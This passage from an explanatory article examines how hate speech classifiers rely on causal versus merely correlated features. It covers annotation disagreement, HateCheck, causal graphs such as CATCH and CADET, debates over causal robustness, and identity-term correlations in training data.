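# Causal and correlational features in hate speech detection by language models

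## Hate speech detection and the question of which features a classifier uses

Hate speech detection is the task of automatically deciding whether a piece of text, usually a social media post, attacks or demeans people for belonging to a protected group, which is a group that shares a characteristic such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Platforms use detectors to find posts for removal or human review, and social scientists use them to estimate how much hate circulates online. Most detectors today are language models, programs that have learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text. A classifier is a program that reads a post and outputs a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful".

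A feature is any property of a post that a classifier can respond to, such as a single word or something more abstract like hostility. Some features make a post hateful, while others only appear alongside hate in the training data. A classifier can do well on posts that resemble its training data by relying on either kind, and the difference may show only on posts that don't.

### The label and who assigns it

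International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's working definition covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares that definition with nine others, from bodies such as the Council of Europe and platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. The wordings and thresholds differ, but all ten require that the text target people for a protected characteristic and be hostile to them.

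Hostility without a protected target is abuse or offensive language. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which builds definitions from separate components, classes content with malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual as offensive language. Such content becomes hate speech when it is motivated by inherent characteristics that the speaker attributes to the group. In practice the terms overlap. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), researchers use both "offensive" and "abusive" as umbrella terms that include hate speech, with intent mattering more for "abusive". In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) criticised many studies for conflating hate with offence, and sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Many later experiments merge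 the last two categories, so "not hateful" includes a good deal of offensive text.

The same text can receive different labels under different definitions of hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a widely used set of test posts, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of it. Under this definition, "I hate women" is hateful. An earlier version of Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy also banned expressions such as "I hate" when aimed at such a group. The current version does not list it, and The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) quoted internal training materials that class such statements as allowed.

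Dataset builders typically ask several annotators, often crowdworkers, to apply the definition of hate speech to each post, then reduce their answers to one label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that take a simple majority, 27 that bring in extra annotators and nine that discard posts on which annotators disagree. A single label makes sense when the guidelines ask everyone to apply one interpretation, but it loses the differences in judgement that builders set out to record when they invite annotators to judge for themselves.

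Annotators can disagree widely about these labels. HateXplain is a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, a network with little moderation, labeled hateful, offensive or normal. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives its annotator agreement as 46%, which counts as moderate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement was between hateful and offensive, the distinction a hate speech detector has to make.

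### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model, often BERT or RoBERTa, that has been trained further on labelled posts. The model splits a post into words and word fragments and represents each as a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer using the surrounding text. One list represents the whole post, and a small final layer, the classification head, turns that list into a score for "hateful". During training, an algorithm compares the score with the annotators' label and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error. Girón and colleagues, for example, ran at most five passes over each dataset. The procedure includes no definition of hate speech, so beyond its pretraining the classifier learns what "hateful" means only from the labelled posts, and it can end up using any feature that predicts the labels.

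A prompted model is a large language model that receives the task in words, with no further training. One prompt in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, contains short definitions of hate, abuse and neutral language, a tweet, and the question of which definition applies. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a written reason. A prompted model's notion of hate comes from both its earlier training and the prompt.

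*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes fine-tuned BERT-type models as still dominant on hate speech benchmarks. This is probably because training on a dataset lets a classifier learn that dataset's peculiarities, an explanation repeated in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). Their lead is no longer secure, however, as Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found in *To Jev or Not?* when they tested fine-tuned and prompted models on the same posts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, using a prompt, clearly beat DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on a dataset DistilBERT had been trained on. But DistilBERT and a much simpler word-counting classifier both did slightly better than GPT-6 Sol at distinguishing hateful, offensive and normal posts in HateXplain.

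### Scores and distribution shift

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags as hateful; a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes.

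Results from Paschalides and colleagues show the trade-off between recall and precision. Their HateXplain test set held 1,924 posts, 594 of them hateful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found 94% of the hateful posts, or about 558, but only 49% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged roughly 580 posts that were not hateful. Its F1 was about .64 for the hateful class and .71 for the non-hateful class, for a macro-F1 of about .68. GPT-6 Sol had lower recall (.78) but higher precision (.64), and its macro-F1 was .776.

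Accuracy would be misleading here because hate is often rare. In the two datasets that Röttger and colleagues used for training, 5.8% and 5.0% of posts were hateful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the time. Macro-F1 gives such a classifier a low score. On a set of social media comments of which 24% were hateful, labelling every comment non-hateful would score .431, and one small model that flagged nearly everything scored .220.

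These scores describe performance on a particular set of posts. Distribution shift is a difference between the posts a classifier trained on and the posts people use it on, such as a different platform, different targets, newer slang or a different labelling rule. Paschalides and colleagues found that DistilBERT reached a macro-F1 of .80 to .82 on unseen posts from the same dataset it trained on. When trained on the social media comments just mentioned, it scored .429 on texts that annotators had written to fool classifiers and .273 on HateCheck. Some of that drop may come from reliance on features that only accompany hate. But the datasets also differ in definition, source and annotators, so the lower scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

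### Four sentences

The simplest features are surface cues, such as slurs, swear words and hashtags, which a program can read directly from the text. Identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "women" or "Muslims", are also surface cues.

Sentiment is how positive or negative the feeling expressed in a text is. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) measured it word by word, using a lexicon of human ratings rescaled to run from -1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Aggression is hostile or threatening expression, whoever its target is. Negative sentiment and aggression often occur together, but a sentence about mourning is negative without being aggressive.

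Four short sentences show that these features are only loosely related to the label. The first two come from *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022), and the other two from Nejadgholi and colleagues.

| Sentence | Identity term | Sentiment of the wording | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate women" | yes | negative | yes, under most definitions |
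| "I hate oranges" | no | negative | no |
| "Muslims are grieving" | yes | negative | no |
| "You are so smart for a woman" | yes | positive | demeaning; the label depends on the definition |

Negative sentiment does not make a sentence hate speech, even when the sentence also contains an identity term. "I hate oranges" is as negative as "I hate women" but demeans no one. "Muslims are grieving" names a protected group and carries negative feeling, but it attacks no one. The label depends on how the sentiment relates to the group. "I hate women" directs the negative feeling at the group, while "Muslims are grieving" describes a feeling the group has.

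"You are so smart for a woman" is hard to classify as hate speech. Nejadgholi and colleagues gave it as an example of toxic language, which is a broader category. It insults women by implying that they are usually not smart, so it may count as implicit hate, which uses irony, stereotype or coded language rather than slurs or open insult. A policy that prohibits only direct attacks might not cover it.

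Aggression is not a reliable test for hate speech either. HateCheck includes "I will hurt you." and "Death to all capitalists." as non-hateful cases because neither targets a protected group. Some sentences can't be judged without context. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that "They are terrible" is toxic after "These people are immigrants" but harmless after a remark about computers.

### What makes a post hateful, and what makes a model flag it

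What makes a post hateful depends on the post's meaning and the definition of hate speech being applied. This is easily confused with the question of what makes a particular model output "hateful", which depends on the model.

A crude hate speech classifier could use an identity rule, which flags every post that contains an identity term, a sentiment rule, which flags every post with negative wording, or a combined rule, which requires both. All three rules correctly flag "I hate women" and wrongly flag "Muslims are grieving". Only the sentiment rule flags "I hate oranges", also wrongly. If every post that mentioned a group in a dataset was hateful and negative, and every other post was positive, all three rules would score perfectly, so the score would not show which rule a classifier used.

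A classifier that flags any post naming an identity group will flag "Muslims are grieving" but not "Neighbours are grieving", although neither is hateful. The word "Muslims" causes the flag without making the post hateful. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data and the classifier relies on it. A causal feature is one whose change, with all else held fixed, would change whether the post is hateful. In "I hate women", the target is a causal feature because replacing "women" with "oranges" removes the hate. Researchers disagree about whether sentiment is a causal feature.

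The sentiment rule also ignores the target, which matters to hatefulness, so it gives "I hate women" and "I hate oranges" the same label. According to Balkır and colleagues, a perfect model would need a target such as "women" to flag the first sentence, but would never flag a post merely for mentioning women. They also stress that all trained classifiers depend on correlations in their data, but may depend on different ones. Counting words in the dataset cannot show which correlations a classifier uses. Finding out requires an intervention, which means changing a feature and observing the output.

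The annotators' label is an imperfect stand-in for the answer to the first question. A model can follow a written definition and still contradict the dataset's labels. Paschalides and colleagues prompted models with and without each dataset's own definition and compared the results. Adding the definition changed as many as 28% of a model's predictions. Across 28 comparisons, agreement with the labels rose significantly in eight, fell significantly in eight, and showed no clear change in the rest. Intervening on the input shows what changed the model's prediction, but deciding whether it should have changed still requires a judgement about the post.

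### HateCheck

Many experiments on these questions use HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues built because it is hard to tell from overall scores on ordinary test posts where a classifier goes wrong. It has 3,728 short English test cases in 29 functional tests, each of which isolates one ability. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, such as threats, dehumanisation, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain non-hateful text that resembles hate, including "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants", negated hate, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and replies that quote hate to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues based their choice of tests on earlier research and on interviews with 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate.

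Most of the cases come from templates. The researchers wrote sentences with a gap, such as "I hate [IDENTITY].", and filled the gap with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This produced many cases with little effort and gave each group the same number. It also made the suite similar to an experiment. Wang and Song count 421 templates that appear in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. If a classifier flags one version of a template and passes another, the identity term must be responsible, because nothing else in the sentence differs. Posts collected from a platform rarely allow that inference, since people write about different groups in different words.

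The labels are also unusually reliable. Five annotators checked each case, and their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers removed 22 cases on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same templates. They had already left out humour because their interviewees did not agree on when a joke is hateful.

HateCheck's test cases are clear, but they average about nine words and lack conversational context. More than two thirds are hateful, far above the share in the training datasets. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness. For example, a classifier that handles "I hate [IDENTITY]." correctly for all seven groups may still fail on a sarcastic reply in a long thread.

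## Causal graphs of hate speech and the case for causal features

A causal graph is a diagram of what causes what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly causes the second. The diagram summarises a set of equations. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, write them in roughly this form:

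V ← f(direct causes of V, noise)

Each variable gets its value from its direct causes and from unobserved noise. Arrows point from cause to effect because changing a cause changes its effect, but not the reverse. A missing arrow from one variable to another means that the first has no direct influence on the second.

### Confounders and interventions

A master's thesis by Hernández (2024), *Large Language Models and Causal Analysis*, contains a small graph of hate in online comments, whose four variables are a comment's meaning, its sentiment, whether it is offensive, and whether it is hateful. Meaning influences the other three, and sentiment and offence both influence hate.

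A comment's meaning is a confounder because it affects both how offensive and how hateful the comment is. A comment that disparages a group is likely to be both more offensive and more hateful than a comment about the weather. Offensive comments would therefore be hateful more often than polite ones even if offensive wording had no effect on whether a comment is hateful.

An intervention gets around this by setting offence to a chosen value. On the graph, that deletes the arrow from meaning to offence, since the researcher now decides whether the comment is offensive. The effect of offence on one comment is then a difference between two probabilities:

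effect = P(hateful | offensive, same sentiment and meaning) − P(hateful | not offensive, same sentiment and meaning)

The average effect is the difference between a comment's two versions, averaged over all comments. Only one version of each comment exists, so a researcher has to estimate the other, for example by comparing comments with similar confounders. *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* (Founta and Specia, 2021) describes a study that paired good and bad conversations from the same Wikipedia page, so that the page's topic could not explain the difference between them.

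Hernández used the backdoor criterion to choose which variables to hold fixed. These variables must block every path that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause, and they must not include anything the supposed cause affects. Sentiment and meaning meet both conditions in this graph. But if making a comment more offensive also makes it more negative, which seems likely, then the graph is missing an arrow from offence to sentiment, and holding sentiment fixed hides part of the effect. Data on the four variables can't generally settle which way such an arrow points, so the estimate depends on the graph being correct.

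### The CATCH and CADET graphs

Two overlapping teams at Arizona State University have published more ambitious graphs, each as the basis for a detector. The detector CATCH comes from Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection*. Its graph fits on one line:

platform → target → text ← causal component → label

In Sheth and colleagues' causal graph, the platform influences whom people attack. The target and a hidden "causal component", which stands for whatever makes content hateful, produce the text, but only the causal component determines the label. The researchers based the arrow from platform to target on datasets from Gab, YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, in which the mix of targets differed. Earlier research had also linked YouTube and Reddit more with hate based on gender, and Twitter and Gab more with hate based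 on race. For the rest of the graph, they relied on an intuition that the core properties of hate are the same whoever the target is, and that only their intensity varies.

That intuition doesn't quite fit the graph. If hate against one group is usually more intense than hate against another, and intense posts are more likely to be labeled hateful, then the target influences the label, and the graph is missing an arrow from target to label. The graph also implies that target and label are uncorrelated across a collection of posts, because they have no common cause and neither influences the other. Yet Sheth and colleagues built CATCH partly because detectors rely too much on identity terms, which wouldn't help a detector unless they correlated with the label. Something outside the graph must produce that correlation, such as the way researchers choose posts for a dataset.

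The graph behind CADET, from Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, has more parts:

- context → motive, target and style
- motive, target and style → text
- true motive and context → label

"Context" covers a platform's moderation policies, its users and the wider political atmosphere. It confounds everything else because it shapes both what people write and how their posts get labelled. "Style" is whether a post is explicit or implicit. A strict platform may push hateful users towards irony and coded language, so style and label correlate differently there than on a lenient platform. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish the motive a post displays, which depends on context, from the writer's true motive, which does not.

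The CADET graph suggests an intervention that changes the style while keeping motive and target fixed. A stream of misogynistic slurs and a remark about needing a woman to do the chores can express the same prejudice, and a detector should flag both. CADET aims to recover only the true motive. But the label in the graph also depends on context, so two platforms could label the same motive differently, and a detector that used only the motive would be wrong on one of them.

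Both graphs are hypotheses, and Zhao and colleagues use that word for theirs. Both teams had data showing that the mix of targets differs between platforms, but they supported the arrows into the label by argument alone. The platform affects the label in CADET's graph but not in CATCH's.

### Writer's intent or reader's judgement

The graphs also differ on whether the label comes before or after the text. In Hernández's graph, hate is something readers perceive, so the label is an effect of the text. In CADET's, the label reflects a motive that the writer had before writing. In CATCH's, text and label are both effects of a hidden component. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the direction of causation in such tasks "somewhat vexed", since a writer may have the label in mind while writing, but an annotator has to read the text to assign it.

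In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use the way a dataset was collected to decide whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Whichever existed first is usually the cause. One of their examples, classifying a writer's intent, closely resembles hate speech detection. If writers state their intent before writing, the intent causes the text. If other people annotate the intent after reading the text, the text causes the label. By this test, the text causes the label in a typical hate speech dataset, because annotators label posts that already exist.

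On the reader's view, a researcher can test whether a feature is causal by editing it in the post and seeing whether annotators change their answer. The way annotators read has to stay constant across platforms, but new guidelines or new annotators can change it. On the writer's view, editing the words doesn't change the intent. Slurs, negative sentiment and aggression are then effects of hate, and the detector has to infer the hate from them. Writers who want to avoid moderation can suppress these effects without changing their intent.

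The causal direction between text and label should also affect how well a model adapts to new data. Jin and colleagues start from the principle that the process producing an effect shares no information with the process producing its cause. When the text causes the label, a change in what people write should not change the labelling process, so a model should be easier to adapt to a new kind of text. In published results on adapting language models to new domains, they found a mean gain of 5.18 in 22 cases where the input caused the label, against 1.26 in 11 cases where the label caused the input. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.57 in the first group. They also warn that selective publication and unequal research effort may have exaggerated the difference.

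A mistake about direction can make a remedy backfire. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied models whose output should not depend on some property Z of a text. They call a model f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z and all else the same. For hate speech, Z might be which protected group a post names. Researchers rarely have both versions of a post, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what an invariant model must look like in ordinary data. If the text causes the label, and a confounder links the label to the group named, the detector should flag the same share of posts about each group. If the label causes the text, it should flag the same share of the hateful posts about each group, and likewise the same share of the non-hateful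 ones.

The two requirements usually conflict. If 30% of the posts naming one group are hateful and 10% of those naming another are, a detector that made no mistakes would meet the second requirement but fail the first. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards useful information when the group named correlates with the rest of the text.

They tested both requirements on Amazon reviews, training BERT with a penalty for violating one or the other. In one task, the label was whether readers found a review helpful, which the text caused. In the other, the label was whether the product was clothing, which influenced what the text said. The penalty that matched the causal direction made models less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. In the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive than training with no penalty. A team that wants to use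 this method to make a hate detector ignore group names would first have to decide whether its labels record intent or readers' judgement.

### The robustness argument

Researchers want detectors to use causal features mainly because of distribution shift. The argument runs as follows:

1. The relation between causal features and the label is the same on every platform.
2. The relation between shortcuts and the label changes from platform to platform.
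3. So a detector that uses causal features transfers better to a new platform than one that uses shortcuts.

Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) stated a strong version of the first premise in *PEACE*, writing that causal cues are "immune to distribution shifts". The paper describes a detector that the same five researchers built before CATCH.

In a hypothetical example, the presence of an identity term correctly predicts the label for 90% of posts on platform A, because most posts there that name a protected group are hateful and few other posts are. On platform B, where people name groups in all sorts of conversations, it is correct for 50%. A derogation feature, which indicates whether a post demeans someone for belonging to a group, is correct for 80% of posts on both platforms. Its errors occur because the detector sometimes misclassifies irony.

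| Detector (invented) | Correct on platform A | Correct on platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the identity term | 90% | 50% |
| Uses derogation | 80% | 80% |

A developer who tests only on A will choose the identity term and won't see the problem until someone uses the detector on B. Giving the detector both features doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that half the posts on A are hateful, that each feature is equally reliable on hateful and non-hateful posts, and that their errors are independent. When the features disagree on A, the odds are 9 to 4 that the identity term is right, so a detector trained on A will follow the identity term every time and still get only 50% on B.

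The causal feature isn't always more accurate, however. If a quarter of the posts come from B, both detectors get 80% right overall, and with fewer posts from B the shortcut does better. If the identity term were right for 85% of posts on B, the shortcut would do better on both platforms, even though its accuracy would still drop between them and derogation's would not. The argument therefore also has to assume that the shortcut becomes unreliable enough to cancel its initial advantage.

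### Testing the premises

The first premise is doubtful for hate speech because definitions differ. "I hate women" is hateful under HateCheck's definition but allowed under Meta's internal guidance, so posts with the same wording and target can get different labels. Founta and Specia also note that causal diagrams can differ greatly between platforms and types of speech, and that people of different backgrounds interpret the same slur differently. The premise is more plausible if one definition applies everywhere and only the posts change.

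Even well-established causal relations can fail to hold in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, point to evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. They tested the argument for causal features on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables of facts about people rather than text, and each task included a natural shift, such as from one group of patients to another. For each task, they used existing research to identify features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking. They did not count high blood pressure as one because diabetes raises the risk of it, not the reverse.

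Models that used every available feature matched or beat models restricted to causal features in all 16 tasks, both on familiar data and on new domains. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the most common outcome. Restricting models to causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between domains. In the five tasks with features caused by the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

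Nastl and Hardt don't think this refutes the theory, which guarantees only worst-case performance. A causal model has the smallest worst-case error if a shift can change the features in any way and by any amount while the process that produces the outcome stays fixed. It may still do worse than other models on every platform people use. The theory also assumes that the data include all direct causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt doubt that ordinary datasets meet these assumptions, and they think it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods work.

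Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many of the supposedly causal features were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while for many non-causal features that relation hardly changed. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified features, or there were unmeasured confounders. Machlanski and colleagues then simulated data in which non-causal features helped in training. The model using all features performed best when the non-causal features kept the same relation to the outcome in the test data, but the model using only the causal feature performed best when that relation reversed.

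The reply protects the theory but makes it somewhat less useful. If a feature counts as truly causal only when its relation to the outcome stays the same, the first premise is true by definition, and nobody can tell in advance which features it covers. Nastl and Hardt chose their causal features from published research in well-studied fields and apparently still ended up with unstable ones. People who choose causal features for hate speech have less research to draw on.

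The second premise has exceptions too. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones, where one symptom looks different in the two populations but another may not. The stable symptom is an effect of the disease rather than a cause, but a model that leaves it out discards good evidence. Founta and Specia propose training a detector on one network and treating good results on another as evidence that its features are causal, but a non-causal feature that is stable across both networks would also pass this test.

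Kostin and colleagues also worked out when causal knowledge helps a developer who has a large amount of data from the old domain and a few labelled examples from the new one. Their analysis covers linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model. The developer has several candidate sets of features that might be stable and must find the best. That is possible only if the candidates' errors in the new domain differ by at least roughly

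log(number of candidates) / number of labelled examples from the new domain

When the gap is smaller, no method can choose reliably, and halving the gap doubles the number of examples needed. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, which is why causal knowledge is most useful when the new domain is very different. In the invented case, the two detectors are 30 points apart on platform B, so a small labelled sample would be enough to choose between them. If the identity term predicted the right label for 78% of posts there, the same sample would be little help in choosing.

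It is also hard to decide what counts as a shortcut. One proposal treats every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, on the grounds that context can always reverse a word's meaning. In response, Eisenstein invented a set of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this tendency, and someone who guesses the sentiment from the dish alone is right with probability (1 + α)/2. That is 90% when α = 0.8 and 50% when α = 0, the same figures as for the identity term on platforms A and B. Yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review never changes its sentiment, so the dish does not cause the sentiment, however strong the correlation.

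A causal feature can also be uncorrelated with the label. If reviewers write "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious" equally often, the word "delicious" doesn't correlate with sentiment, even though replacing it with "disgusting" would reverse the sentiment of either review. Correlation therefore can't separate causal features from shortcuts, and Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of "spurious" is possible without knowledge of the task. The example does give the second premise some support, because how often people praise pizza can easily change from one group of reviewers to another, whereas the meaning of "delicious" rarely changes. By the same reasoning, the groups that a platform's users talk about should change more easily than what it means to demean someone.

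### Sentiment and aggression

Sheth and colleagues built PEACE, a detector guided by sentiment and aggression, because they consider both to be causal cues. They cite studies in social science and psychology that identify several signs of hate, including a user's history and the surrounding conversation. They chose sentiment and aggression because a program can measure both from the text alone, on any platform. They argue briefly that the two are causal. Anonymity, they say, makes people more aggressive when they express hatred, so aggression could indicate hate. They add that hateful content is meant to denigrate, so its sentiment indicates hate as well.

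These reasons support a link, but the causation seems to run from hate to the cues. A person who hates a group writes aggressively and negatively about it because of that hatred, so aggression and negative sentiment are symptoms of hateful intent. Symptoms can be useful, and even stable, but the claim that causes stay the same across platforms gives no reason to expect symptoms to do so. The cues would be causes only if a reader's judgement made a post hateful and changing the post's sentiment or aggression changed that judgement.

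Negative emotion can make a particular post abusive. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, give the example "I know these people. They are disgusting", which might stop being abusive if a different word replaced "disgusting". Across posts in general, however, they call the relation between negative emotion and abuse a strong correlation rather than causation, because negative emotion is neither globally necessary nor globally sufficient for abuse. Offensive jokes and stereotypes often don't contain it, and a sentence saying that a group is oppressed contains it without being abusive. A detector that treats negative emotion as sufficient will wrongly flag posts by people describing discrimination against them.

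This standard is too strict as a test of causation. Smoking causes lung cancer, although it is neither necessary (some non-smokers get the disease) nor sufficient (many smokers don't). The examples do show that negative emotion causes abuse only in some contexts. Nejadgholi and colleagues come close to this position. They avoid calling the problem a spurious correlation because that term usually implies an irrelevant feature, and they consider negative emotion relevant and important.

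*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a finer distinction by treating necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. A feature's necessity is the probability that a post would lose its label if the feature changed. Its sufficiency is the probability that a post without the label would gain it if someone added the feature. Both probabilities depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts to describe a feature in general.

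Features that are low on both necessity and sufficiency are irrelevant. In a film review, for example, replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name shouldn't change the predicted sentiment. Other features, such as the word "not", are high on necessity and low on sufficiency. "Not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence but has no fixed sentiment of its own, so a model has to combine it with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues found that methods for removing unwanted features from a model's internal representation worked for irrelevant features but significantly hurt performance when the feature was necessary.

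Negative sentiment is more like "not" than like "Spielberg". Its necessity is high in openly hateful posts, where kinder wording would usually remove the hate, and low in implicitly hateful ones. Sheth and colleagues, who developed PEACE, later accepted part of this in the CATCH paper, where they wrote that sentiment and aggression suit explicit hate better than implicit hate, and that choosing cues by hand may overlook others. If so, a detector that relies on these two cues should transfer well between platforms where people are openly hostile, but poorly to one where they have learned to be subtle.

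### The identity term

Identity terms are the hardest features to classify as causal or as shortcuts. Hate speech by definition has a protected target, and a detector with no information about the target could not tell "I hate women" from "I hate oranges". But over-reliance on identity terms is a standard example of a shortcut, and CATCH sets the target aside because targets vary by platform.

Part of the confusion comes from treating several features as one. A post can name a group without attacking it, as "Muslims are grieving" does, and it can attack a group without naming it, as "They are terrible" does after a sentence about immigrants. Which protected group a post attacks is also a separate matter from whether it attacks one. The features behave differently under the distinction that Joshi and colleagues draw:

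| Feature | Necessary for hate speech? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| An identity term | No: "they" can refer to a group | No: "Muslims are grieving" |
| One particular protected group as the target | No: another protected group would do | No: "I love immigrants" |
| Some protected group as the target | Yes, by definition | No: "I love immigrants" |
| Negative sentiment | No, if implicit hate counts | No: "I hate oranges" |
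| Aggression | No, if implicit hate counts | No: "I will hurt you." |
| Hostility towards people for belonging to a protected group | Yes | Yes, once it passes the definition's threshold |

The last feature is a relation between hostility and its target, and both are necessary. A detector's prediction should therefore depend on whether the target is a protected group, but not on which protected group it is. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the prediction. Replacing "women" with "Muslims" in "I hate women" is an invariance test, while replacing it with "oranges" is a sensitivity test.

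CATCH's graph can accommodate this if its target variable records only which group a post attacks, and its causal component represents whether that group is protected. The eight target categories that Sheth and colleagues use make this split difficult, because they include social class alongside race, religion and others. Under a definition like HateCheck's, which excludes "Death to all capitalists", a detector needs the target's category to determine whether a post is hate speech.

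## Correlations found in hate speech datasets

Researchers counted words in training data and found that identity terms correlate with hate labels. Those counts started the worry that detectors rely on shortcuts. CATCH's causal graph, which came years later, can't explain why the correlation exists.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". It was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it was likely to make someone leave the discussion, a definition much broader than hate speech. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

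### Measuring the correlation for one word

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log₂ [ P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the word and the label are unrelated, and each additional point means that they occur together twice as often. In a sample of 100,000 comments with the same share of toxic comments as Dixon and colleagues' test set (9.6%), their percentages imply that 500 would contain "gay". About 48 of those 500 would be toxic if the word were unrelated to toxicity. But 3% of the 9,600 toxic comments contain it, which is 288, or six times as many. The PMI is log₂ 6, or about 2.6. A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would be right about 58% of the time.

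Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms and published percentages for 13. The same calculation gives very different results for different terms:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | PMI with "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 2.6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 2.3 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 2.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 0.4 |
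| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 0.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | −1.6 |

In this dataset, words about homosexuality correlate most strongly with toxicity. "Black" and "white" correlate with it only weakly, so it would be wrong to say that identity terms in general predict toxicity here.

PMI is unreliable for rare words. The score for "bisexual" suggests that the word indicates a harmless comment, but the word appears in only about one of the roughly 12,000 toxic comments (0.01%). A word that occurs once in the whole dataset, in a toxic comment, gets the highest possible PMI. Earlier studies set arbitrary frequency cutoffs to deal with this problem. *Competency Problems* (2021) instead proposes a significance test that accounts for both how often a word appears and how closely it is associated with one label.

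### How a correlation gets into a dataset

Abuse is rare enough to make random sampling expensive. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain between 10 and 300 abusive ones. Dataset builders therefore look where they expect to find more, and each step can link a word to the label:

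1. They choose a platform, and with it the subjects its users discuss and the groups they attack.
2. They search for keywords, or collect posts from particular pages or accounts. If a keyword leads to a heated argument about one topic, the abusive posts share that topic's vocabulary, and the dataset may contain few harmless posts about it.
3. They keep what the search returns, even if a few people wrote most of the abusive posts. Those people's favourite words then go with the label as well.
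4. They ask annotators to label the posts. Annotators who misread a dialect or a reclaimed slur link its vocabulary to the label.

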